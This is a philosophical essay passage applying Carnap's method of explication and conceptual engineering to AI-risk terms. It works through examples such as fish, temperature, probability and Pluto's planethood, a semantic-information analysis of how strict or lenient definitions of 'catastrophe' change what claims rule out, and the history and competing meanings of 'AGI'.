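# Making "AGI", "catastrophe" and "disempowerment" precise: Carnapian explication and conceptual engineering of AI risk terms

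## What is explication, and how does it differ from defining a word?

Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can take its place for a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a leading logical empiricist, first used the word for this method in a 1945 paper on probability and explained the method most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the vague concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Scientists and mathematicians had made such replacements long before Carnap described how to make and judge them.

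Many terms in writing about AI risk are candidates for explication. The sentence "AGI could cause a catastrophe that disempowers humanity" contains three terms with no agreed limits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's, but informed people may differ over whether a system qualifies if it does most office work well but cannot learn a new job as a recruit would. An accident that kills ten thousand people is a catastrophe for most purposes, though perhaps not for someone who studies human extinction. If citizens still vote but their governments follow the advice of software that nobody can check, it is hard to say whether they have been disempowered. Two people could therefore both accept the sentence while expecting quite different futures, or disagree about it while expecting the same one.

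A clear case is something to which a term plainly applies or plainly does not. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and the death of everyone on Earth is clearly a catastrophe. In a borderline case, competent speakers are unsure or disagree even when they have all the facts. Someone may hesitate to call a system AGI only because they have not seen its test results, and seeing them may settle the question. In a borderline case, further results would not help because the word has no rule that covers the case.

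### The two steps

The first step is to clarify the explicandum, which Carnap thought philosophers often fail to do. *Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025) quotes his complaint that they ask "What is causality?" or "What is life?" and start answering before they have checked that the word is clear enough to investigate. He recommended saying which use of the word one has in mind and giving examples of what falls inside and outside it. For instance, one might use "salt" to mean the stuff in the kitchen, not the much wider class of compounds that chemists call salts. One might use "true" as it applies to statements and reports, leaving aside "a true friend" and "a true democracy".

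None of this can be exact, because the explicandum is inexact, but it does narrow down the word's possible meanings. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that the step begins with a word, which may have several meanings, and ends with one concept. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the mathematician and philosopher Johann Heinrich Lambert described much the same groundwork in 1771: separating a word's meanings, collecting its synonyms, gathering examples and counterexamples, asking what purposes people use it for, and tracing its history.

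The second step is to specify the explicatum by stating rules for its use. The explicatum for kitchen salt is sodium chloride, NaCl. For "true", Carnap pointed to the logician Alfred Tarski's definition for sentences of formal languages. A definition is the usual way to state the rules, though Carnap did not insist on one. Both sides of such a definition express the new concept, and the old one does not appear in it. The claim that the new concept should replace the old one for some purposes is separate and needs its own defence.

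That defence cannot show that the explicatum is correct, because an explication starts from something inexact, so there is no exact fact for the answer to match. Carnap contrasted this with "What is the product of 3 and 5?", where both the question and the answer are exact. He wrote that asking whether an explication is right or wrong "makes no good sense", and that one should ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. Brun gives an example from the foundations of mathematics. Ernst Zermelo identified the number two with the set {{∅}}, and John von Neumann identified it with {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set. These are different sets, so at most one of them could be what people meant by "two" all along, but either works for arithmetic.

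Explication is still not a matter of taste, because there are true and false answers about whether an explicatum leads to contradictions, whether it leaves out whales and whether it figures in any known law. But there is no true or false answer about whether it captures the explicandum exactly.

### The four tests

Carnap listed four requirements for a good explicatum, all of them matters of degree.

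Carnap's first requirement is similarity. People should be able to use the explicatum in most cases where they have used the explicandum, but "close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted". His example is the everyday concept *fish*, which once covered more or less any animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap labelled *piscis* to keep the two apart. A *piscis* is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life, which excludes whales and seals.

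Whales were once clear cases of fish, and zoologists reclassified them anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, separates two ways in which an explicatum may depart from ordinary use. It may settle cases that were open before, as Tarski's account of truth does with the paradoxical sentence "This sentence is not true", which may turn out not to be a well-formed sentence. Or it may overturn cases that were never in doubt, when there is enough to gain elsewhere. How much overturning is acceptable depends on what the explicatum is for. Brun reads Carnap's "most cases" as the cases that matter for the purpose, and he adds that nobody meant *piscis* to replace *fish* at the fish market.

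The second requirement is exactness. The rules for the explicatum must have an exact form, and they must place it in "a well-connected system of scientific concepts". Temperature easily meets this requirement. With a thermometer, we can tell whether one room is 0.1 °C warmer than another, which we can't do by feel, and physicists can connect the reading with pressure, volume and much else. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that exactness comes in degrees, although Carnap sometimes wrote as if the explicandum were simply inexact and the explicatum simply exact. On their view, an explicatum can later become an explicandum. This has already happened to *Piscis*, since biologists now exclude whales mainly on grounds of ancestry and Carnap's definition is out of date.

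The third requirement is fruitfulness, which for Carnap meant that the concept is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". These are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. This requirement explains why zoologists stopped classing whales as fish. Animals that live in water have few other properties in common, whereas cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have many, so more general statements hold of them. Carnap imagined a rival concept, *piscis\**, that is just as exact as *piscis* but closer to everyday use because it includes whales and seals. He said zoologists did not consider it because it would have been much less fruitful.

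Österblom doubts that *piscis\** could have been as exact, because defining a fish as an animal that lives in the sea leaves it unclear whether animals that live there some of the time count. The doubt is fair, but Carnap's point that an exact concept can be unfruitful still holds. One could rule that a fish is any animal that spends more than half its life in water. Apart from some trouble with measurement, that is a sharp line, but hardly any biology would follow from knowing which side of it an animal falls on. Carnap also mentioned cases from psychology in which researchers defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws that connected it with anything else, and dropped it. Later authors broaden fruitfulness to include how well a concept serves a stated purpose, rather than only how many laws it helps to state. This change matters a good deal for AI terms, because there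 are few laws about them.

Simplicity is the fourth and least important test. Carnap noted that many complicated concepts have turned out to be very useful. He judged a concept's simplicity by the form of its definition and the form of the laws connecting it with other concepts. Simplicity matters when several candidates do about equally well on the other three tests, and scientists then usually choose the simplest.

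Carnap gave no rule for weighing the tests against one another, and his readers disagree about which matters most. In a 1963 reply to critics, he called greater precision "the only essential requirement". Dutilh Novaes and Reck consider fruitfulness arguably the most important, but Österblom thinks Carnap cannot have meant this, because he so often described the whole task as a gain in exactness. Brun takes the fish example as evidence against Carnap's statement, since *Piscis* would be the better concept for zoology even if it were as vague as *fish*. He would therefore require only that an explicatum be no vaguer than the concept it replaces. Carnap's examples seem a better guide here than his general statements, because it is easy to produce an exact definition that has no other merit, as the discarded quantities in psychology show.

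### Warm, warmer, temperature

Carnap also sorted concepts into three kinds. A classificatory concept puts things into classes, such as warm and cold or metal and nonmetal. A comparative concept, such as warmer, orders things without numbers. A quantitative concept, such as temperature, assigns numbers. He thought science tends to move from the first kind towards the third, because quantitative concepts allow finer descriptions and more comprehensive laws.

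The move from *warmer* to *temperature* also shows how similarity works in practice. Write T(x) for the temperature of x. Carnap required that, in most cases,

if x feels warmer than y, then T(x) > T(y).

The words "in most cases" leave room for a scientific concept to differ from the everyday one it came from. Suppose a person enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room may well feel warmer the second time, even though the thermometer gives the same reading or a slightly lower one. People accept the reading and say they were mistaken about the room, rather than concluding that temperature is a bad replacement for warmth.

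Carnap also considered a stricter condition: if x does *not* feel warmer than y, then T(x) is not higher than T(y). He rejected it because people can't feel small differences in temperature. A concept that satisfied the condition would have to ignore those differences too, which would make thermometers much less useful.

An explication doesn't have to replace a classificatory concept with a comparative or quantitative one. *Fish* and *piscis* are both classificatory. Numerical scales also differ in which comparisons they support. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who ran a discussion group with Carnap at Harvard in 1940, later distinguished scales with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius, from scales whose zero marks the absence of the quantity, such as Kelvin. Because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Likewise, a score of 80 on a test of an AI system's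 abilities doesn't necessarily indicate twice the ability that a score of 40 does.

### Two concepts behind "probability"

Carnap developed his account of explication while working on probability. De Benedetto (2023) recounts that, in the clarifying step, Carnap realized that two different notions lay behind the intuitive one. One, which he named probability₁, is degree of confirmation, or how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. The other, probability₂, is long-run relative frequency, or how often an outcome occurs over very many trials.

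Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, uses a coin to separate two closely related senses of "probability". Suppose someone knows only that a coin has either two heads or two tails and that it will be tossed. Given that evidence, the probability of heads is plausibly 1/2. But the physical probability that the coin lands heads is either 0 or 1, depending on what is on its faces. The answers "1/2" and "0 or 1, but I can't tell which" are compatible because they concern different senses of the word.

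Carnap drew the same conclusion about a dispute among his colleagues. John Maynard Keynes and Harold Jeffreys had defended a logical theory of probability, while Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach had defended a frequency theory. Carnap thought the controversy was futile because the two sides had theories of different concepts, both of which were worth studying.

The lesson is easy to forget, even for the person who taught it. Within degree of confirmation there are again two things that one might mean by "the evidence E confirms the hypothesis H". In the notation of probability theory, where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, they are:

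- absolute confirmation: P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold;
- incremental confirmation: P(H | E) > P(H).

Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to two in a hundred. The result confirms the disease incrementally, because the chance is now twenty times higher, but not absolutely, because two in a hundred is below any sensible threshold. Carnap admitted in the preface to his book's second edition that parts of the first had confused the two kinds of confirmation. Carl Hempel had shown that a handful of plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this absurd result to the same confusion, since some of the principles hold for absolute confirmation and others for incremental.

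Terms used in discussing AI risk can be ambiguous in the same way. One speaker uses "AGI" for what a system can do and another for what it has done to the economy, so a definition that suits the first may look absurd to the second. When clarification reveals two explicanda, a single compromise definition is likely to serve neither, and it is usually better to give each its own explicatum with a different name.

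### Reports, stipulations and analyses

A recent example from astronomy helps show how explication differs from other ways of saying what a word means. Astronomers kept finding bodies in orbit around the Sun that resembled the nine known planets, and they had no binding definition for deciding which ones counted as planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union resolved that a planet is a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition, so only the other eight kept their status. Some planetary scientists still oppose the definition.

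A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, so it can be true or false. A 2005 dictionary that didn't count Pluto as a planet would have misreported usage. The International Astronomical Union was not reporting usage when it excluded Pluto in 2006, so its definition can't be wrong in that way.

A free stipulation gives a word a meaning without regard to what it meant before, as when a mathematician writes "let us call such a number *happy*". Nobody can object that the word ordinarily means something else. The Union did not have that freedom. If it had defined "planet" as a body with rings, astronomers could fairly have objected that this was no replacement for the concept they had been using.

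Explication is most closely related to conceptual analysis, the attempt to spell out what competent speakers already mean by a word. A single clear counterexample can refute an analysis. For example, "cold-blooded vertebrate with gills" fails as an analysis of the old concept *fish*, which included whales, but it may still succeed as an explication if it is useful enough to zoology. Explication also uses analysis in its clarifying step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the full procedure as an analysis of given meanings, followed by the stipulation of a new meaning based on that analysis.

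Brun argues that explication replaces a concept rather than merely sharpening it, and a notion of precision from the philosopher Arne Naess, which Carnap liked, helps to show why he is right. Roughly, one expression is more precise than another if all its admissible readings are also admissible readings of the other, and the other has more. By that standard, *piscis* is not a more precise version of *fish*, because every admissible reading of the everyday word included whales. *Piscis* is a different concept that took over some of the old one's uses. This is why Carnap corrected himself from "transforming" a concept to "replacing" it, and why the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson complained that explication changes the subject.

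### From explication to conceptual engineering

Carnap liked to compare choosing a language for science to choosing a motor for a freight airplane, because in both cases one asks what the thing is for. In 1990 Richard Creath, who edited Carnap's letters, called this outlook "conceptual engineering". Simon Blackburn and Robert Brandom later used the phrase independently, for somewhat different things. It now names a field, which Herman Cappelen characterizes as the assessment and improvement of concepts.

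Conceptual engineering includes more than Carnap's method. Kevin Scharp proposes to replace the concept of truth, in some theoretical contexts, with two concepts that do not generate paradoxes, a project much like Carnap's own. Sally Haslanger proposed a definition of "woman" in terms of social subordination, to make an injustice visible and so help to end it. Her proposal achieves little unless many people adopt it. Österblom argues that explication does not face this difficulty, since a concept can be useful in a theory whether or not the public adopts it. That holds for "fish" and "temperature". It is less clear for "AGI" in a commercial contract or "catastrophe" in a statute, where a definition has an effect only if the parties and the courts apply it.

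## How can one tell what a definition gains and loses?

Whether a new definition is an improvement depends on what people want the term for. Carnap judged a definition's fruitfulness by the general laws it helps to formulate, but many people who need "AGI" or "catastrophe" defined have other purposes. A lawyer drafting a licence wants to know when a right lapses, a legislator wants to know which accidents a company must report, and a forecaster wants a question that will have a definite answer in ten years. Once the purpose is settled, one can work out how the new definition affects the claims people make with the term.

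### Usefulness beyond laws

Brun (2017), in *Conceptual re-engineering*, lists fruitfulness and simplicity among the things one might want from a concept. Others are finer descriptions, wider scope, the power to explain or to predict something new, and help with practical decisions. He gives no general ranking. One can decide how much each matters, and how much similarity to the old concept to give up, only within a particular project.

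Brun also points out that most of these merits belong to whole systems of concepts. For example, if someone defines AGI as a system that does most tasks at human level, the definition is no more exact than "task" and "human level", and those need explication too.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher had already objected that Carnap's emphasis on laws is a poor fit for biology, the earth sciences and the human sciences. He proposed to call a concept fruitful if it helps answer questions that matter, either for practical reasons or because we are curious about them. Mark Pinder instead counts an explicatum as fruitful to the extent that adopting it would bring the people explicating the concept closer to their theoretical goals. The progress must come through the ordinary course of inquiry, so a bad definition does not count as fruitful just because it happens to give someone a good idea.

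Pinder applies this to the 2006 vote on the definition of "planet". The International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood, after considering a shorter one without that condition. Under the shorter definition, Pluto would have stayed a planet and the newly discovered Eris would have become one. The two definitions served the goal of clear naming about equally well. But the Union also wanted its categories to reflect what astronomers had learned about the solar system, and the longer definition did this better. The astronomer Steven Soter had compared the mass of each body with the combined mass of everything else in its orbital neighbourhood. The ratio is above 5,000 for each of the eight planets, 0.33 for the largest asteroid, 0.1 for Eris and 0.07 for Pluto. Bodies with a high ratio swept up or scattered the debris around them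 as the solar system formed, while the others stopped growing early. The extra condition therefore connects "planet" with the history of the solar system.

Pinder has in mind goals whose achievement would improve a theory. Sally Haslanger's question is broader. In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) separates three ways of taking a question of the form "What is X?". We may want to know what our concept of X is, what kind of thing, if any, we have been picking out with the word, or what the point of having the concept is and which concept would serve that point best. Haslanger takes the third approach, on which, she writes, "the world by itself can't tell us what gender is". People have to decide which phenomenon they need to think about and let the word refer to it. The same holds for AGI, because knowing what a system does on tests doesn't settle which abilities we ought to group under one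 name.

Haslanger speaks of *legitimate* purposes, and the adjective matters because a definition can serve a bad purpose well. For example, a company that has promised to share its profits once it builds AGI might want a definition that no system will ever meet. The right objection is to the company's purpose, and critics can raise it only after someone has stated that purpose openly.

Her method has a political aim. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *Carnapian explication and ameliorative analysis*, argues that it has a good deal in common with Carnap's, including a political side. Either method can produce improved versions of everyday concepts, and these may change how people live together.

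### Four purposes for a definition of AGI

Where to draw the line around "fire" can depend greatly on the purpose. A smoke alarm goes off when someone burns the toast, but few people would give it up for that reason, because sleeping through a real fire is so much worse than a false alarm. An insurance policy needs a narrower notion, so that the insurer and the householder can agree afterwards whether there was a fire. A fire service planning next year's shifts may do best to count all call-outs, including the false ones. Neighbours who shout "Fire!" to one another don't need a definition.

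Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, distinguishes four similar purposes for a definition of AGI:

- **Settling verdicts.** Independent and competent evaluators must be able to determine whether a given system qualifies, and parties with a stake in the answer must not be able to bend it.
- **Coordinating vocabulary.** The definition has to give different groups a common way of talking. It can stay fairly vague.
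- **Forecasting.** The definition has to support well-calibrated predictions. This favours quantities with a measurable trend, even if they would make poor public standards.
- **Triggering protection early.** The definition has to prompt action before harm occurs. False alarms are tolerable here, though they would not be in a standard for verdicts.

A little arithmetic shows why the last purpose calls for a lower threshold. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous. Suppose needless precautions cost F and failing to take needed ones costs M. The expected cost of taking precautions is then (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of doing without them is pM. Precautions are cheaper on average when

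p > F / (F + M).

If a regulator considers a missed danger nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense for it to act once p exceeds 5%. A court deciding whether a contract has ended may consider both errors equally bad, which puts its threshold at 50%. The regulator and the court could therefore need different thresholds even if they had the same evidence about the same system.

A definition might count a system as AGI once it scores 90 on some published index of ability tests. Forecasters would like this because they could plot past scores and extend the line. A clear number also helps in reaching verdicts, but it is less useful if the developer chose the tests or trained the system on them, or if the index changes so much between versions that old and new scores are not comparable. Relying on the definition for early protection could be dangerous, because a system might become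 very good at designing pathogens while its overall score is still 60.

An economic definition might count a system as AGI once it can do most jobs more cheaply than people. Aguilera Briones considers such definitions appropriate for forecasting effects on employment but not for measuring cognition directly, because a system may displace workers through low cost and large scale without matching their abilities. This definition would suit a regulator who needs early warning even less than the index would, because the clearest evidence that a system meets it would be an upheaval that had already begun.

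Aguilera Briones chooses to design for verdicts, arguing that regulatory triggers, contractual rights and investment depend on public yes-or-no answers about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones admits that this choice is open to dispute, and scores based on it would not carry over to the other purposes. Aguilera Briones also adapts Carnap's four tests to suit verdicts. Similarity, for example, requires the definition to keep the breadth and the comparison with humans that people associate with general intelligence, and fruitfulness requires it to support comparable verdicts over time.

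The people who write a definition should also be independent of the outcome, which Carnap did not require. Zoologists had no financial stake in how whales were classified, whereas a company may gain or lose a great deal when a court or regulator declares that AGI exists. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a financial interest doesn't make a definition bad, but it is a reason for outsiders to want some say in how the definition is applied and revised.

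The four purposes can overlap. A statute may be meant both to trigger protection early and to settle who has broken the law. A single threshold will probably do one of these jobs badly, so the drafters might do better with two, which need not both be called "AGI". A low threshold would oblige a developer to report and take precautions, and a more exact one would decide liability.

### How much a claim rules out

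Once the purpose is fixed, it helps to have a way to measure how a definition changes the claims that contain the term. Carnap and the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on one in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), which set out to measure the information in what a sentence means. The mathematical theory of information that engineers already had, due largely to Claude Shannon, dealt with how rare a signal is and deliberately left out its meaning.

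They hold that a sentence is informative because of the possibilities it excludes. Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person has four possibilities, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible outcomes. The sentence "The first inhabitant is a young man and the second is a young woman" leaves open only the sex and age of the third, so it is compatible with 4 outcomes and excludes the other 60, which make up its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* expresses the same idea in more modern terms, defining the content of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is false.

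To get a number, one gives each possibility a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Write m(A) for the total weight of the situations in which A is true. The content measure is

cont(A) = 1 − m(A).

With equal weights, the census sentence has content 60/64, or about 0.94, and "The first inhabitant is male" has content 0.5. A sentence that is true in every situation has content 0. If A logically implies B, then A excludes everything that B excludes, so A's content is at least as great as B's.

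The second measure is logarithmic:

inf(A) = −log₂ m(A).

Its unit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The census sentence answers four such questions, about the sex and age of each of two people, and −log₂(4/64) is 4.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted both measures because their intuitions about "amount of information" conflicted. Suppose someone learns several unrelated yes-or-no facts in a row. On the first measure, these add 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, because each new fact excludes half of the remaining possibilities. On the second, each adds 1. It seems right that independent facts should count equally, and also that the information in two claims should add up only if the claims have no consequences in common. No single measure satisfied every such demand, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that the phrase had at least two explicanda and gave each its own explicatum,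 much as Carnap had done with "probability".

For most comparisons of definitions, the first measure is easier to read because it is a share of the possibilities. The second, logarithmic measure is more useful for claims about very rare events. If one claim is true in a thousandth of the possibilities and another in a ten-thousandth, the first measure gives 0.999 and 0.9999, which look almost the same, while the logarithmic measure gives about 10 and 13.3.

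A sentence with high content can still be false, and its high content is no reason to believe it. A contradiction has the most content, since it excludes everything; Carnap and Bar-Hillel call it "too informative to be true". If someone defined AGI so demandingly that no possible system could qualify, "AGI will arrive" would have content 1 and could not be true, while "AGI will never arrive" would be trivially true and have content 0.

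A definition is not a hypothesis about the world. Aguilera Briones points out that no test result can refute a definition of AGI. The definition has to provide conditions that competent people can apply. If we stipulate that a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a million people, then the sentence "A catastrophe kills at least a million people" is true in every future. On the content measure it has content 0, like "17 × 19 = 323". The content lies in claims that use the term, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe before 2050", and changing the definition changes which futures those claims exclude.

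### Sixteen futures

Suppose there are sixteen possible futures, all with equal weight. Four clearly contain a catastrophe, eight clearly contain none, and four are borderline.

The claim "A catastrophe occurs" clearly excludes the eight futures without one, which carry half the total weight. Its denial, "No catastrophe occurs", clearly excludes the four futures with one, which carry a quarter. The remaining quarter belongs to borderline futures, in which neither claim clearly fails. If one of these comes about, the person who warned of a catastrophe and the person who offered reassurance can both say they were right.

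An exact definition has to classify each borderline future as a catastrophe or not. A strict definition might count only the four clear cases as catastrophes, and a lenient one might add all four borderline futures. A "mixed" definition might count three of the clear cases, two of the borderline futures and one future that plainly contains no catastrophe. Definitions that rely on something easy to measure are often mixed. A threshold in dollars, for instance, might leave out a famine among very poor people and include a stock market fall that hurt hardly anyone.

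| Definition | Futures that count as catastrophes | Clear futures on the wrong side | cont("A catastrophe occurs") | inf("A catastrophe occurs") | cont("No catastrophe occurs") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Lenient | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 6 of 16 | 2 of 12 | 0.625 | 1.42 | 0.375 |

The two columns headed "cont" must add up to 1 in every row, because a denial is false exactly where the original claim is true. So cont(not-A) = m(A), and a definition that adds content to a claim removes the same amount from its denial. The strict definition gives the warning more content and the reassurance less. Under the lenient definition, a developer who promises that its system will cause no catastrophe rules out eight futures. Under the strict one, the same promise rules out only four, and the developer keeps it in every borderline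 future. People who want to sound reassuring with little risk of being wrong therefore have a reason to prefer strict definitions, and people who want their warnings to prove correct have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

The choice of definition affects forecasts just as directly. If the weights are someone's probabilities, that person should put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% under the lenient definition and 25% under the strict one. Two experts who publish these figures may appear to disagree by a factor of two even though they agree about all sixteen futures.

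A conditional promise, like a denial, becomes weaker when the term it depends on is defined more strictly. "If a catastrophe occurs, the developer will compensate the victims" is false only in futures that have a catastrophe and no compensation. Suppose the developer pays in half of the futures that count as catastrophes under either definition. The promise then rules out four futures under the lenient definition and two under the strict one. A demanding definition of AGI similarly weakens any promise that begins "Once we have built AGI, we will …".

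One has to look at content and misclassification separately, because the content figures don't show whether a definition misclassifies clear futures. The mixed definition makes two such mistakes. A definition that counted all four clear cases and two borderline futures would make none, but it would also cover six futures, so the warning would again have content 0.625. A definition that counted only four of the clearly harmless futures would give the warning content 0.75, the same as under the strict definition, while misclassifying eight of the twelve clear futures.

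The count of two mistakes in twelve doesn't show how much each mistake matters, which again depends on the definition's purpose. The mixed definition leaves out one clear catastrophe, which is a serious fault in a rule meant to trigger protection. It also includes one future that clearly has no catastrophe, which would be acceptable in such a rule but not to an insurer.

### Weights and values

The sixteen equal weights were a choice, and different weights can change the results. If the clear catastrophe that the mixed definition leaves out has a weight of 0.25 and each of the other fifteen futures has 0.05, the content of the warning is 0.60 under the strict definition, 0.40 under the lenient one and 0.70 under the mixed one, which moves from second place to first. The strict definition still gives the warning more content than the lenient one, and does so whenever every future has some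 weight, because every future it counts as a catastrophe also counts under the lenient definition. The order of two definitions depends on the weights unless they are related in this way.

Equal weights rule out learning from experience, even though they can seem neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives an example with four individuals and one property, which also yields sixteen full descriptions of the world. Suppose the individuals are four power grids and the property is failing this year. If all sixteen descriptions have equal weight, the probability that the fourth grid fails is one half, and it remains one half after the other three have failed. Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew this, and considered equal weights suitable only where such learning hardly matters.

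One alternative gives equal weight to each possible *number* of failures, from none to four, and divides each number's weight evenly among the descriptions with that many failures. After three failures, the probability of a fourth is now 80%. The weight of the description in which all four grids fail rises from 1/16 to 1/5, so the content of "All four grids fail" drops from about 0.94 to 0.80.

Carnap proposed conditions that any reasonable weighting should meet. Two of them are that no possible description should have weight zero, and that swapping the names of the individuals should make no difference. Both weightings of the grids meet these two conditions, so the conditions narrow the choice but don't settle it. For something like the future of AI, there isn't even an agreed list of possibilities. If every item on a list gets equal weight, someone who lists five varieties of disaster and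 lumps all the good outcomes together has raised the weight of disaster before making any argument. The numbers in the example are therefore useful for showing how a definition works and checking who gains from it, but not as estimates.

A definition can also lose a term's value judgement, and the measure doesn't capture this loss under any weighting. Calling an event a catastrophe implies that it is terrible, and usually that people should have tried to prevent it. The description "an event that kills at least a million people" doesn't include that judgement, even if most readers supply it themselves. Yet if the two descriptions fit exactly the same futures, claims made with them count as having the same content. Aguilera Briones finds a similar mixture of description and appraisal in "intelligence", which has several features of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested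 concepts. Because such concepts combine the two, people may keep disagreeing about them after they have agreed on the facts.

Drafters who replace the old word with a neutral label such as "Category 3 event" may lose the condemnation it carries, and with it some of the reason for anyone to act. If they keep the word, the condemnation tends to attach to whatever the new definition covers. Under the mixed definition, a future in which nothing terrible happens would still officially contain a "catastrophe", and newspapers would report it as one.

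### Questions to put to each definition

Once the purpose is stated, there are four questions to answer about any proposed definition. They are fairly easy to answer for the Union's definition of "planet".

- **Which borderline cases does it decide, and which way?** Eris and several similar bodies were in doubt before 2006, and the definition excluded them. Some doubt remained about how round a body must be and how clear its neighbourhood.
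- **Which clear cases does it lose, and which clear non-cases does it let in?** It loses Pluto, which takes more justification than excluding a doubtful body such as Eris. The Union's definition did not turn any asteroid into a planet.
- **What does it connect the term with?** The third condition ties being a planet to the way a solar system develops. For a term in a contract or a statute, the connections to look for are with tests that people can carry out and with decisions that somebody has to make.
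- **What meaning does it drop?** Hardly any in this case, since calling something a planet neither praises nor condemns it. A definition of "catastrophe" or "disempowerment" may drop a great deal, and one has to look at what people were using the word to do, because the content of their claims will not reveal it.

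## What does "AGI" mean before anyone makes it precise?

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is newer than most of the ideas people attach to it. Researchers in the 1950s already hoped to build thinking machines, but they called that aim "artificial intelligence". Several groups took up "AGI" at different times and for different reasons, so the term's history is a good place to begin Carnap's clarifying step.

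### From arms races to press releases

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), in which the physicist Mark Gubrud considers how new technology would affect military rivalry. He defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in practically any industrial or military operation that needs a human mind. They need not be conscious or work like a brain. His argument depends on their ability to replace people. Human beings slow down an arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, and a war machine that could run itself would not be slowed in these ways.

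Few people noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they needed a title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he thought "Real AI" was too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had rejected "strong AI" partly because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He didn't love the new phrase either, because he thought that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

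At first the name mainly distinguished research on general intelligence from the work on single tasks that much of the field had turned to. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that made everyone else's research look frivolous. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, says that many in the AGI community regarded AGI as the old "AI" with a letter added. About forty researchers came to a workshop in 2006, and annual conferences followed from 2008. The participants agreed that intelligence should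 be studied as a whole but disagreed about what AGI was.

Companies took up the term after 2012, as neural networks improved, and began to present their results as steps towards AGI. OpenAI used it in its charter and tied it to economically valuable work. Meanwhile, physical skills dropped out of the idea. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell recounts that "AGI" came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A machine that cannot grease a car may well be AGI by this later usage, though it falls short of Minsky's prediction.

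By September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, the term had also taken on more demanding meanings. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who finds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or are wondering whether a machine is conscious. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines, had earlier called AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

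### Six things people mean

At least six explicanda lie behind the word.

| What "AGI" may mean | Clear case | Clear non-case | Disputed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of ability | Minsky's predicted machine | A pocket calculator | The large language models of 2023 |
| Parity with a human | A machine that equals a competent adult at everything the adult can do | A chatbot that can barely hold a conversation | OpenAI's Astra (2026) |
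| Ability to learn new things | A machine that starts out knowing little and learns cookery, Finnish and bookkeeping from experience | A program that sorts lists | A language model that has been through most of the internet |
| Autonomy | A system that runs a mine for years and decides for itself what needs doing | A translation program that waits for each sentence | An agent that works unattended for days on a goal someone gave it |
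| Capacity to do paid work | A system that employers could use in nearly any job | Deep Blue | An assistant with which one programmer does the work of three |
| Start of a transformed era | A world in which machines do the research and wage labour has gone | The year a new chess program comes out | The years since chatbots became common |

**Breadth.** Musser describes the first large language models as barely articulate but general, whereas a calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because these models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They conceded that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) objects that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thereby ranked arithmetic and factual accuracy below translation and writing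 code without explaining why.

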